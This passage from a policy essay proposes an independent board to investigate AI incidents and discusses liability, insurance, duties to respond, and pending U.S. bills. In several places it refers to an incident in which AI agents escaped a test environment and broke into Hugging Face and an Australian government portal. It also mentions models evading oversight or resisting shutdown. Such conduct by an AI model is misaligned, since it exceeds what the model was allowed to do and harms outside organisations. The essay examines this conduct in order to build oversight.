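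1. **Knowledge of the danger.** A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against a risk that it knew about or should have known about. A dated letter to the chief executive makes it very hard to claim ignorance.

2. **A safer design.** In many states, someone who claims that a design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. If two competitors had adopted the recommendation, the worker's lawyer could point to their products. The developer could answer that the change would have created other risks, and a well-argued refusal written at the time would support it.

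3. **Breach of a standard.** The worker could also cite any consensus standard that included the measure.

4. **Punitive damages.** Courts award these to punish a defendant, on top of the compensatory damages that cover the victim's losses. Plaintiffs generally need to prove much more than an ordinary mistake, and a company that knew of a danger and chose to leave it alone is an obvious candidate.

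5. **The directors' own duties.** In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who in bad faith made no effort to monitor a central risk or ignored clear warnings about it. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people, a Delaware judge let such a case proceed in 2021, partly because Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it. Few of these suits succeed, but an AI board could make ignorance harder to plead by sending serious recommendations to the directors as well as the chief executive.

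All of this depends on someone being injured and suing. Many of an AI board's most useful recommendations would come from near misses, where nobody has a reason to sue.

### The verdict against Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was severely injured. Nineteen months earlier, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and Tesla had not replied.

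The NTSB's recommendation helped the plaintiffs before the trial. Florida allows punitive damages against a carmaker only for a "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a jury could consider punitive damages against Tesla (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). She cited the recommendation, which one of the plaintiffs' experts had quoted, and evidence that Tesla had the technology to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads.

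Less than three weeks later, Bloom kept the recommendation from the jury. Her *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025) applied section 1154(b) to the NTSB's reports and recommendations, and barred witnesses from relying on them. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that the statute covers only lawsuits over the accident in the report, and that the NTSB had written about a different Autopilot crash. Bloom disagreed in her order of July 20. She reasoned that a "matter mentioned in the report" can be a design fault as well as an accident, so the plaintiffs could not use the report in a case about the same alleged fault.

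The table shows what the two orders allowed the plaintiffs to put before the jury.

| Evidence | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| The NTSB's recommendations to Tesla | No |
| The NTSB's reports and findings of probable cause | No |
| Factual reports by NTSB investigators | Yes |
| Three earlier crashes in which Tesla drivers were distracted | Yes |
| Tesla's written admissions about 18 other crashes | Yes, but without further detail |
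| The car safety regulator NHTSA's findings on earlier frontal crashes | Yes, but only to show that Tesla knew of the danger |

Regulators' reports are not protected from use in court as the NTSB's are, so the jury could hear from the regulator with power over Tesla but not from the NTSB, which had warned the company first.

Tesla argued about what it had known when it sold the car, but Bloom held that what it learned after the sale might count too, because it could update cars already on the road. Many AI models run on the developer's own servers, where the developer can change them at any time, so a recommendation that arrived long after a model's release could still serve as a warning.

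In August 2025 the jury set total compensatory damages at $129 million and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share came to $42.57 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025). Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, while this one killed a bystander. Jurors may have found it harder to hold Tesla's warnings to drivers against someone who had never seen them.

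Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page lists the case as pending.

In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the case for punitive damages failed once Judge Bloom excluded the NTSB's conclusions. It also relied on a Florida appeals court decision that refused to allow punitive damages over a similar crash because Autopilot met all industry and regulatory standards. Bloom had already ruled that the earlier case was different because there was more evidence against Tesla in hers.

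Tesla's argument about standards should worry anyone who wants to turn recommendations into consensus standards. An injured person can cite a strict standard, but a company can defend itself by citing a weak one that it may have helped to write. If the Eleventh Circuit accepts the argument, an AI board would have another reason to oppose vague draft standards.

The parties also disagree about how to apply Florida's cap, which normally limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. If the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the cap is 3 × $42.57 million = $127.71 million, and the total falls from about $243 million to about $170 million. If it counts the full $129 million, the cap is $387 million and does not reduce the award. Michigan Public (2025) reported a similar disagreement over the meaning of a cap that the two sides had agreed on before the trial.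 The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

The plaintiffs proved that Tesla knew of the danger without showing the jury any NTSB recommendations. The NTSB probably contributed more through the facts its investigators found than through its recommendations. No one can know whether seeing a recommendation would have led the jury to award more, and the appeal could still overturn the award.

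It is also unclear how much the verdict improved safety. Tesla has since settled several other cases, including one in September 2026 over a driver who died when his car hit a fire truck in California. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), reported that the terms are confidential. Such a settlement compensates a family, but other companies can't learn from it, and outsiders don't know whether Tesla promised to change anything. Some Florida legislators want to limit the liability of companies that make driver assistance systems. Their bill stalled in committee in March 2026, the same site reported in July, but its sponsor can bring it back.

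### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law is moving in plaintiffs' favor. A new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law, covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It replaces rules from 1985, under which lawyers argued about whether software was a product. The new directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

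Claimants do not have to prove that the maker was careless. They have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Several provisions make this easier for someone suing an AI developer:

- **Disclosure.** Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
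- **Presumption of defect.** The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- **Complexity.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely.
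- **Updates.** A company stays responsible for defects that arise from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but a developer would need good records of what its system did. That gives it a selfish reason to adopt a recommendation on logging. A developer that kept no records would have nothing to disclose, but it would also have little evidence to answer a claimant who relied on the complexity rule.

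A court must consider all the circumstances when judging whether a product is defective. The directive lists some of them, including recalls and other safety interventions by "a competent authority" or by the company itself. An AI board's recommendation probably would not count as an intervention by an authority, because in EU product law "competent authority" normally means a body with legal powers over products. But the list is not exhaustive, so a judge could still consider the recommendation as evidence of the safety that people were entitled to expect. If the EU's AI Office requested the same measure from the developer, that request would be more likely to count as an intervention, because the Office has legal powers. Even then, under the directive's preamble, an intervention does not by itself create a presumption of defect.

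EU aviation law makes a similar compromise. A safety recommendation never creates a presumption of blame or liability, but EU law does not exclude it from evidence as completely as American law does.

The directive would not have covered the Hugging Face incident. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data they do not use professionally. Hugging Face is a company, and the model mainly responsible for the breach was not on the market. The directive is much better suited to AI products that hurt their users or bystanders than to agents that break out of a laboratory.

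### American law on AI products

American courts have only begun to decide whether AI systems are products. In an early ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with her lawsuit against Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claims and no appeals court reviewed the reasoning.

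Since January 1, 2026, a California law has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm. The law matters when an agent does something no person told it to do. If the injured warehouse worker sued, the developer could not blame the agent, so the case would depend on how the developer had designed and supervised the agent, which is what an AI board would have investigated.

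Some proposals in Congress would expand AI developers' liability, while others would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain technical information. Congress could make compliance with an AI board's recommendations another condition of such protection, but this would increase the board's influence by reducing victims' rights.

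American law also covers business losses poorly. Product liability generally covers injuries and damage to other property, but not purely financial losses, which courts leave largely to contracts. If an escaped agent broke into a company's systems, the company would probably have to sue for negligence or under a computer crime statute, and the statute's requirement to prove intent would again be an obstacle.

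### What insurers have done so far

Insurers can make a safety measure close to compulsory without any new law. After ransomware attacks caused heavy losses around 2020, many insurers refused to sell cyber insurance to companies that did not use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's policy because the company had wrongly stated that it used the technology throughout its systems, and the manufacturer agreed to give up the cover.

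An insurer could similarly ask a developer whether it had received any recommendations from the AI board and whether an outside examiner had confirmed that it carried them out. The developer could lose its policy if it answered falsely. But the cyber insurers were reacting to their own claims, not to an investigator's findings. The closest example of an insurer responding to a board is Zurich, which trained its engineers to spot dust hazards after the Imperial Sugar explosion.

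Many insurers have so far chosen to withdraw from covering AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several types of policy, including those that protect directors. Insurers understandably fear that one fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. An exclusion leaves the insured company to bear its own losses, which may make it more careful, but it also removes an insurer that might have demanded proof of that care.

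A few specialist firms sell insurance linked to tests of AI products. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, wrote its own standard for AI agents, has auditors check products against it, and arranges insurance for those that pass. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers a policy that can pay out if an AI tool performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. These policies are mostly for companies that sell or use AI tools, and they put little pressure on frontier developers to change how they run internal tests.

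New audit laws could give insurers better information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that, from 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risks. An insurer could ask for the audit report and charge more if it showed that the developer had ignored a recommendation. But the paper warns that a finding about one version of a model should not carry over to the next without a new assessment, so the audit behind a yearly policy could become out of date before the policy ends.

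No insurer appears to have announced that it changed a developer's premium or conditions because of an incident investigation. Insurers are also unreliable allies because they profit from lower payouts, whether these come from fewer accidents or weaker liability. An association of American property and casualty insurers joined the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, which asks the Eleventh Circuit to reverse the verdict against Tesla.

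### What a warning might be worth

A simple calculation shows when liability could change a developer's mind:

expected liability per year = chance of an accident × chance of losing the lawsuit × average payment

All the numbers in the following table are assumed. They describe one developer deciding whether to adopt one recommendation.

| | Refuses, and the jury never learns of the recommendation | Refuses, and the jury learns of it | Adopts |
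|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious accident in a year | 2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance of losing the lawsuit | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| Average payment after losing | $150 million | $400 million | $100 million |
| **Expected liability per year** | **$0.9 million** | **$4.8 million** | **$0.1 million** |

Adopting the recommendation saves the developer $0.8 million a year if the jury would never learn of it, and $4.7 million if the jury would. A developer that cared only about money would adopt a measure costing $3 million a year only if the jury would learn of the recommendation. Either way, it would adopt the measure at $500,000 a year and refuse it at $20 million. Telling the jury about the recommendation therefore matters most for measures that cost more than the first saving but less than the second.

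Insurance can remove the incentive that liability gives a developer to adopt a recommended measure. If an insurer pays the damages and charges the same premium whether or not the developer adopts the measure, the developer saves nothing by adopting it. Punitive damages are a partial exception, because some states, including California and Florida, do not let companies insure against those imposed for their own misconduct.

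Liability gives developers too little incentive to prevent the worst accidents, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If an accident could do ten times as much damage as the developer could pay for, the threat of a lawsuit reflects only a tenth of the harm. Liability is therefore likely to work better for faulty products that injure a few people at a time than for the catastrophes that many people fear most from AI.

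### Force or candor

Letting courts use a board's findings gives companies more reason to act on them but less reason to cooperate with the investigation. The NTSB can work under a strong rule keeping its findings out of court because regulators give its recommendations force in other ways. An AI board with no regulator behind it and no power to compel answers would need companies to have stronger reasons both to act on its findings and to cooperate.

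| What a court may consider | Pressure to adopt recommendations | Likely effect on candor |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' facts only, as with the NTSB | Low | Companies have the least to fear |
| Facts, plus the recommendation and the company's answer | Moderate | Small, if interviews stay protected |
| Facts, conclusions and recommendations | High | Companies fight over the wording and their staff say less |
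| The whole file, including interviews | Highest | Lawyers control every conversation |

An English case partly tests the third rule. In *Hoyle v Rogers* (2014), the Court of Appeal decided that a family suing over a fatal crash in a vintage biplane could use the official investigators' report, including the investigators' opinions. The transport secretary and the airlines' international association had warned that this would discourage people from helping investigators, but the court was not persuaded. British air accident investigators have continued to publish detailed reports, which suggests that admitting a report need not ruin an investigating body. However, they have legal powers to obtain evidence, so the case is little reassurance for a board that developers could refuse to cooperate with.

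The second rule looks best for an AI board, with one further limit. A court hearing a case about the original incident would see only the investigators' facts. In a case about a similar accident that happened after the developer's deadline to respond, the court could also see the recommendation, the date the developer received it and the developer's answer. Staff could speak openly about the first incident without their employer worrying that the board's conclusions would decide the lawsuit over it. The company would face more legal risk only if it ignored what the board had learned. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case wanted Judge Bloom to read the existing statute in roughly this way. She had good reasons to think it did not allow this, but a legislature could write one that does.

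Jurors might treat the recommendation as proof that the product was defective, even if the judge told them to consider it only as a warning. The developer should therefore be free to present its reasons for refusing the recommendation, and a sound reason should help its case. Developers would also have more cause to lobby the board over its wording. The board could publish every comment that a developer made on a draft, which would expose the lobbying but not stop it. Lawyers might also write the developer's answers and put as little in them as possible, so the court should be able to see a failure to answer as well.

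An AI board without a statute could not promise any of these protections. It could agree with a developer to keep interviews confidential, but an injured person's lawyer could still subpoena the interview records. The board should explain this to everyone it interviews, even though some will then say less. It can still separate its factual report from its analysis, as the NTSB does, so that a court can use one without the other. It should also get a dated receipt for every recommendation, because a plaintiff may need to prove years later that the developer received it.

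## Giving the board legal backing short of a regulator

A legislature could give an AI board more influence without creating an agency that writes safety rules for the whole industry. It could pass a statute that requires companies to respond to the board's recommendations, even if they remain free to reject them. The statute could require as little as a letter, or it could make a company defend its refusal before an authority that can overrule it.

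### Five duties, from weakest to strongest

| Duty | What the developer must do | Main cost | What the duty needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish an answer | Reply in public by a deadline | A few days of staff and lawyers' time | A public list of missing answers |
| Comply or explain | Adopt the measure or give reasons for not doing so | Engineers' time to work out the reasons | Experts at the board who can judge the reasons |
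| File a repair plan | Set out the steps, the dates and who is in charge | Weeks of planning, and a commitment that outsiders can hold it to | Power to reject an inadequate plan |
| Have the repair checked | Let an outsider test the result | Fees, and access to sensitive systems | Qualified examiners who do not depend on the developer |
| Face referral | Defend a refusal before an authority that can order the measure | Legal fees, delay and possibly the measure itself | An authority with legal power and a deadline for deciding |

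If a developer were advised to keep complete records of its internal tests and only had to publish an answer, it could write that it takes record-keeping seriously. Under comply or explain, it would have to say whether it would keep the records for 12 months and, if not, why. A repair plan would add dates and a responsible manager, and an outside examiner would then look for the records of 60 randomly chosen tests. If the developer refused, the board could pass the case to an authority that could order the developer to keep the records.

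EU aviation law already uses comply or explain, and it covers companies as well as governments. The recipient of a safety recommendation has 90 days to tell the investigators what it is doing in response or why it is doing nothing. The investigators then have 60 days to reply whether they consider the answer adequate. US law requires only the Secretary of Transportation to respond to the NTSB.

Congress went further for the sites that make American nuclear weapons. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which it created in 1988, advises the Secretary of Energy but cannot give orders. The Secretary must accept or reject each recommendation in writing, and normally has 90 days after accepting one to send the board a plan. The department then has a year to finish the work or must explain to Congress why it needs longer. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, the recommendation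 also goes to the president, who decides whether to accept it. Secretaries have accepted nearly all recommendations at least in part, though some plans have taken many years. The method probably works better on a department than it would on a company, because Congress controls the department's budget.

Britain's railways have something close to referral. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch sends most of its recommendations to the safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, and names the company that should act. The regulator must make sure the company considers the recommendation, and has a year to tell the investigators what the company has done or why it has done nothing. The regulator can sometimes compel the company to act, which the investigators cannot do.

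Referral needs an authority to receive it, but an existing one would do. Congress often provides that breaking a particular statute counts as breaking an FTC rule, which allows the FTC to seek penalties. Congress could give the FTC 90 days after a referral to order the recommended measure, order a different one or publish its reasons for doing neither. The developer could present its objections and appeal to a court. The FTC would need more technical staff. Because it could act only on a referral, it would not gain a general power to write rules for AI.

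### What coroners get with a duty to answer

In England and Wales, anyone who receives a coroner's report on preventing future deaths has a duty to respond, but almost nothing enforces that duty. A coroner is a judicial officer who investigates violent, unnatural or unexplained deaths. When an investigation reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner must send a "prevention of future deaths" report to someone who could reduce that risk, such as a hospital, a ministry or a company. Coroners issued 713 of these reports in 2024, up from 569 the year before, according to the Ministry of Justice.

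Recipients have 56 days to answer, unless the coroner gives them longer. They must either describe the action they propose, with a timetable, or explain why they propose none. This comply-or-explain duty is weaker in practice, because recipients face no penalty for staying silent and coroners do not grade the answers. In guidance, the chief coroner also tells coroners to describe their concern and leave the remedy to the recipient, so there is often no specific request to judge an answer against.

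Many answers are never published. France and colleagues (2023), in *Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines*, examined 704 reports from 2013 to early 2022. Of the 1,245 answers that recipients should have sent, 630 (51%) were missing from the judiciary's website. Anis and colleagues (2022) found no response to 60% of the reports they studied on cardiovascular deaths involving anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots). Both studies relied on what the judiciary had published, and some recipients may have sent coroners answers that were not published. The true non-response rate is therefore probably lower, although other hospitals cannot learn from unpublished answers.

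The chief coroner has since begun publishing a list of recipients that fail to answer. The list costs little to publish and is fair, since a recipient can get off it by writing a letter. Its effect is hard to judge because nobody appears to have separated it from the effect of better record-keeping. A rise in published answers could just mean that officials had become better at collecting them.

It is even less clear what recipients did after answering, because no public body has the job of checking. The charity Inquest, which supports bereaved families, has campaigned for a national body to collect such recommendations and follow them up.

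Some reports have contributed to large changes, but only once Parliament became involved. Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old, died in 2020 after long exposure to mold in his family's rented flat in Rochdale. The coroner wrote to ministers in 2022, the family campaigned for a change in the law, and in 2023 Parliament passed a law providing for deadlines by which social landlords must deal with dangerous conditions. The first deadlines took effect in October 2025.

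Technology companies have received these reports too. Molly Russell, 14, died in 2017 after seeing a large amount of material about self-harm and suicide online. In 2022 the coroner wrote to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. The coroner's suggestions included that the government consider separate platforms for children and adults. Binding duties to protect children online came from the Online Safety Act 2023, which was already before Parliament when the coroner wrote.

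An AI board would probably get more replies than coroners do, because it would be writing to a few large companies about incidents already in the news and could ask for something specific. But unless someone had the job of checking, the board would know little more than coroners do about whether its recommendations were followed.

### The proposals in Congress and outside it

Several American proposals cover parts of this scale, but none clearly combines an independent investigation with a duty to make the repair. The table also includes two proposals from outside Congress.

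| Proposal | Who investigates | Who must report or answer | Who follows up | Who can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's investigations board | Five-member board with subpoena power | Witnesses it subpoenas | Unclear | Nobody through the board itself, which stays apart from enforcement |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | A board inside CISA | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Secure AI Development Act | NIST, using voluntary reports | Nobody after an incident | Nobody | Attorney general, over access before release |
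| AI Incident Reporting Act | Nobody named | Developers, to the Commerce Department | Developers add to their own reports | Unclear |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody named; companies preserve evidence | Large developers, to Homeland Security | Homeland Security, in an emergency | Homeland Security, up to a shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organizations | Large developers | The same organizations | Commerce Department, through rules on safety frameworks |
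| GovAI's brief | Independent investigators | Developers | Left open | Left open |
| Amodei's outline | Outside testers and evaluators inside labs | Developers | Unclear | Government, by blocking risky training |

The bills have little time left, because any that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3 must start over, according to Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*. Some lawmakers are interested in trying again. In September, LaCasse reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill. A new House caucus on AI safety has 26 founding members, including seven Republicans, according to Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*.

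#### Bills that create an investigator

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations in September 2026. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The board could subpoena witnesses, employ its own forensic experts, and examine near misses and gaps in federal oversight. Unlike METR and Redwood Research, it would not have to accept OpenAI's limits on what it examined.

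The board would review only hacks by AI agents that affect federal computer systems or critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face is not obviously either. Johnson also reports that in June OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency, and that the company did not learn of it until August. The board could probably examine that case only by linking it to a weakness that also threatened American systems.

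The bipartisan November bill is the ROOT CAUSE Act, which Morgan Luttrell (R-Texas) and Ritchie Torres (D-New York) introduced in the House on November 17. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA. The official title, which Hanson quotes, describes the board's job as finding root causes and developing recommendations, but doesn't mention a duty for anyone to respond to them.

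Placing the board inside CISA is a mistake. CISA helped write the October practices for containing AI agents, so if an incident showed that those practices were inadequate, the board would have to criticize its own parent agency. Congress took the NTSB out of the Transportation Department to avoid this kind of conflict. The board should also be able to choose its cases. The old Cyber Safety Review Board could take up an incident only if the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director assigned it.

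#### Bills that collect reports

Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would let companies, researchers and others report AI incidents to NIST voluntarily. NIST would identify "causal factors" and publish suitable cases in a database that withholds the names of those affected unless they agree to be named. It would have to consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident. These terms might encourage reports, but NIST would rely mostly on what people chose to send it.

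The bill would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board to develop tests and best practices, but not to investigate incidents. The bill's fines, at least $100,000 a day, are for releasing a frontier model without first giving the NSA access to it for 21 days. A company would not be fined for ignoring the lessons of an incident. A separate House text, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives), would have NIST support voluntary reports of flaws in AI systems.

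A bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would make AI incident reporting compulsory. According to his office's announcement, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, developers would have seven days to report events such as a model's attempt to evade human oversight or resist shutdown. The Commerce Department would choose which models the law covers and would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents. The announcement doesn't mention investigations or any duty to fix problems.

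These bills do not include even the weakest duty on the scale, because reporting an incident is different from responding to a recommendation. They could still help an AI board learn of incidents it would otherwise miss.

#### An emergency brake

The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, starts with the power to compel. Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow a model down, restrict access to it, suspend it or shut it down. Ignoring an emergency shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day. According to the same office's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), the department would first have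 to determine that the model posed an unacceptable risk to public safety or national security.

The most useful part for an AI board would require companies to preserve forensic records, including model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and telemetry (the automatic records of its activity). With both, investigators could rerun a failure months later, even if the developer had retired the model.

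A shutdown order would not fix the model, and somebody would have to decide when it could safely run again. An AI board could recommend conditions for the restart, and Homeland Security could keep the order in place until the developer met them. The power would be too blunt for ordinary faults, since the department would not shut down a model with millions of users just because its developer kept test records for six months instead of 12.

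### Licensed private auditors

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would let federal law override state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Depending on how broadly courts read that provision, an AI board could lose the help of California, New York and Illinois before any federal replacement is working.

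In July the two introduced the part on frontier developers separately, as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A developer counts as "large" if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it had. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. An independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, would also assess whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards were good enough. A company could pass the audit by following a weak framework, but it should fail this second assessment.

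To get a license, an organization would have to show how it planned to prescribe corrective action and check that the developer had taken it, which is close to an independent check of repairs. The organization would also have an unusual incentive to recommend adequate fixes. Commerce would have to revoke its license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to carry out the fix was to blame.

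This would give auditors a strong reason to put bad news in writing. It might also give them a reason to recommend everything they could think of, so that whatever went wrong would be on the list. A developer that received 200 recommendations could reasonably ask which ones mattered. Commerce could reduce this problem by making auditors rank their recommendations and counting only the high-ranked ones in their defense.

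A bigger worry is who pays the verification organizations. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities whose issuers paid their fees and could switch to another agency. The FRONTIER Act would ban financial interests between a developer and its yearly auditor and would require rules on the independence of verification organizations. It would be safer still if Commerce assigned each developer a verification organization and replaced it with another every few years.

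Another strength of the bill is that it counts loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt, so it could cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach if the model was large enough. But the bill defines a frontier model by a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and Commerce could raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build highly capable models below the threshold. Commerce should be able to lower it, or to designate a model based on its capabilities.

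Commerce would also set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework and review them each year. This would make the department a regulator in most respects, even if nobody called it one. An AI board could then ask Commerce to change the requirements, roughly as the NTSB does with the FAA.

### GovAI, Amodei and the unanswered question

GovAI's brief covers more of the sequence than any of the bills. It recommends that lawmakers in the EU and American states:

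- extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to models in training, testing and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases;
- specify which data developers must preserve, and make it easier to tell whose agent was responsible;
- try out safe harbors for candid, early reports;
- require developers to plan repairs, follow up to see that they make them, and spread the lessons across the industry.

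On the scale of duties, this goes as far as requiring a repair plan and some form of checking. The recommendations leave open who could order a repair that a developer had refused. That might not matter much in the EU, where the AI Office can already demand safety measures in some cases, but in an American state the attorney general could end up arguing over whether a poor plan broke the law.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has called for an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, but an agency that could only investigate could not make developers change anything. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) goes further and calls for a legally mandated regime in which a government agency would be involved in amending developers' security and safety procedures after an incident. It treats AI development, like aviation and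 civilian nuclear power, as a sector whose failures could threaten national security. A proposal without any power to compel is easier to support, since people who disagree about regulation can still agree on investigation, but developers would quickly learn that they could refuse recommendations without consequence.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much stronger role for government in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His November outline calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. It also includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor.

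These measures mainly concern what happens before the next model, but an AI board could also use them to act on lessons from the last failure. Evaluators already working inside a lab could check a repair without negotiating for access. A government that could block training could make a developer fix a known fault before training a more capable model. Few developers would refuse a recommendation to keep better records if refusing meant giving up a training run.

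### Safe harbors

A safe harbor protects a company from some penalties if it reports a problem promptly and honestly. American aviation has used one since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days to a system run by NASA can generally avoid a fine or a suspended license. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration can still record the violation, and the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

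A safe harbor for AI developers makes the most sense for near misses and for incidents that nobody outside the company could have detected. A pilot's report is usually the only record of a small mistake, but a developer may be reporting something that its victims already know about. If Hugging Face has already found the intruder, OpenAI should not get much protection for confirming it.

Legal protection for developers that report incidents should end if they ignore the board's recommendations. Suppose a developer reports within a week that agents have escaped from a test, and the board recommends better containment within 90 days. The law could waive penalties for the original lapse but withdraw the waiver if the developer neither adopts the measure nor justifies a refusal. This would give developers a reason both to report incidents and to respond to recommendations. People injured in the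 incident should keep their right to sue, because they did not agree to this arrangement.

GovAI is right to suggest a pilot. If protection is too generous, developers will report trivial events to get it. If it is too narrow, their lawyers will advise them to wait before reporting. A two-year trial could compare how many incidents developers reported themselves with how many came to light through victims or the press.

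### Should the investigator also enforce?

Britain separated accident investigation from safety supervision on its railways after two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, killing 31 people. The Railway Inspectorate had done both, so it could end up examining its own failures. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended an independent investigation branch, which began work in 2005.

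An AI board would face the same conflict if it could issue orders. If it required every developer to use a particular kind of test environment and an agent then escaped from one, the board would have to investigate its own requirement. Engineers would also speak less freely to someone who could fine their employer, and investigators might look for the easiest violation to prove instead of the most important cause. Markey's bill keeps the board separate from enforcement and bars it from assigning legal fault.

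The case for having one body both investigate and enforce is stronger for AI than for transport. The NTSB can leave enforcement to the FAA, but AI has no dedicated regulator. If the jobs were split, two public bodies would compete to hire the few people who understand how frontier developers run their tests. The developer would have to explain the same incident twice, and months could pass between the finding and any order. NHTSA, which does both jobs for cars, investigated Autopilot and obtained a recall after Tesla had ignored the NTSB's recommendations for years.

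On balance, investigation and enforcement should stay separate, with a compulsory handover between them. The board would send the enforcer its factual findings, the recommendation and the developer's answer, but not its interviews. The enforcer would have to decide by a deadline and collect any further evidence itself. This duplicates some work, which is a drawback when experts are scarce. In an emergency, the enforcer should act without waiting for the board to finish.

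An enforcer for AI might still refuse many of the board's recommendations, as the FAA does with the NTSB's despite having a deadline to answer them. A referral would at least force the enforcer to make any refusal public and explain it.

### Large firms and political boards

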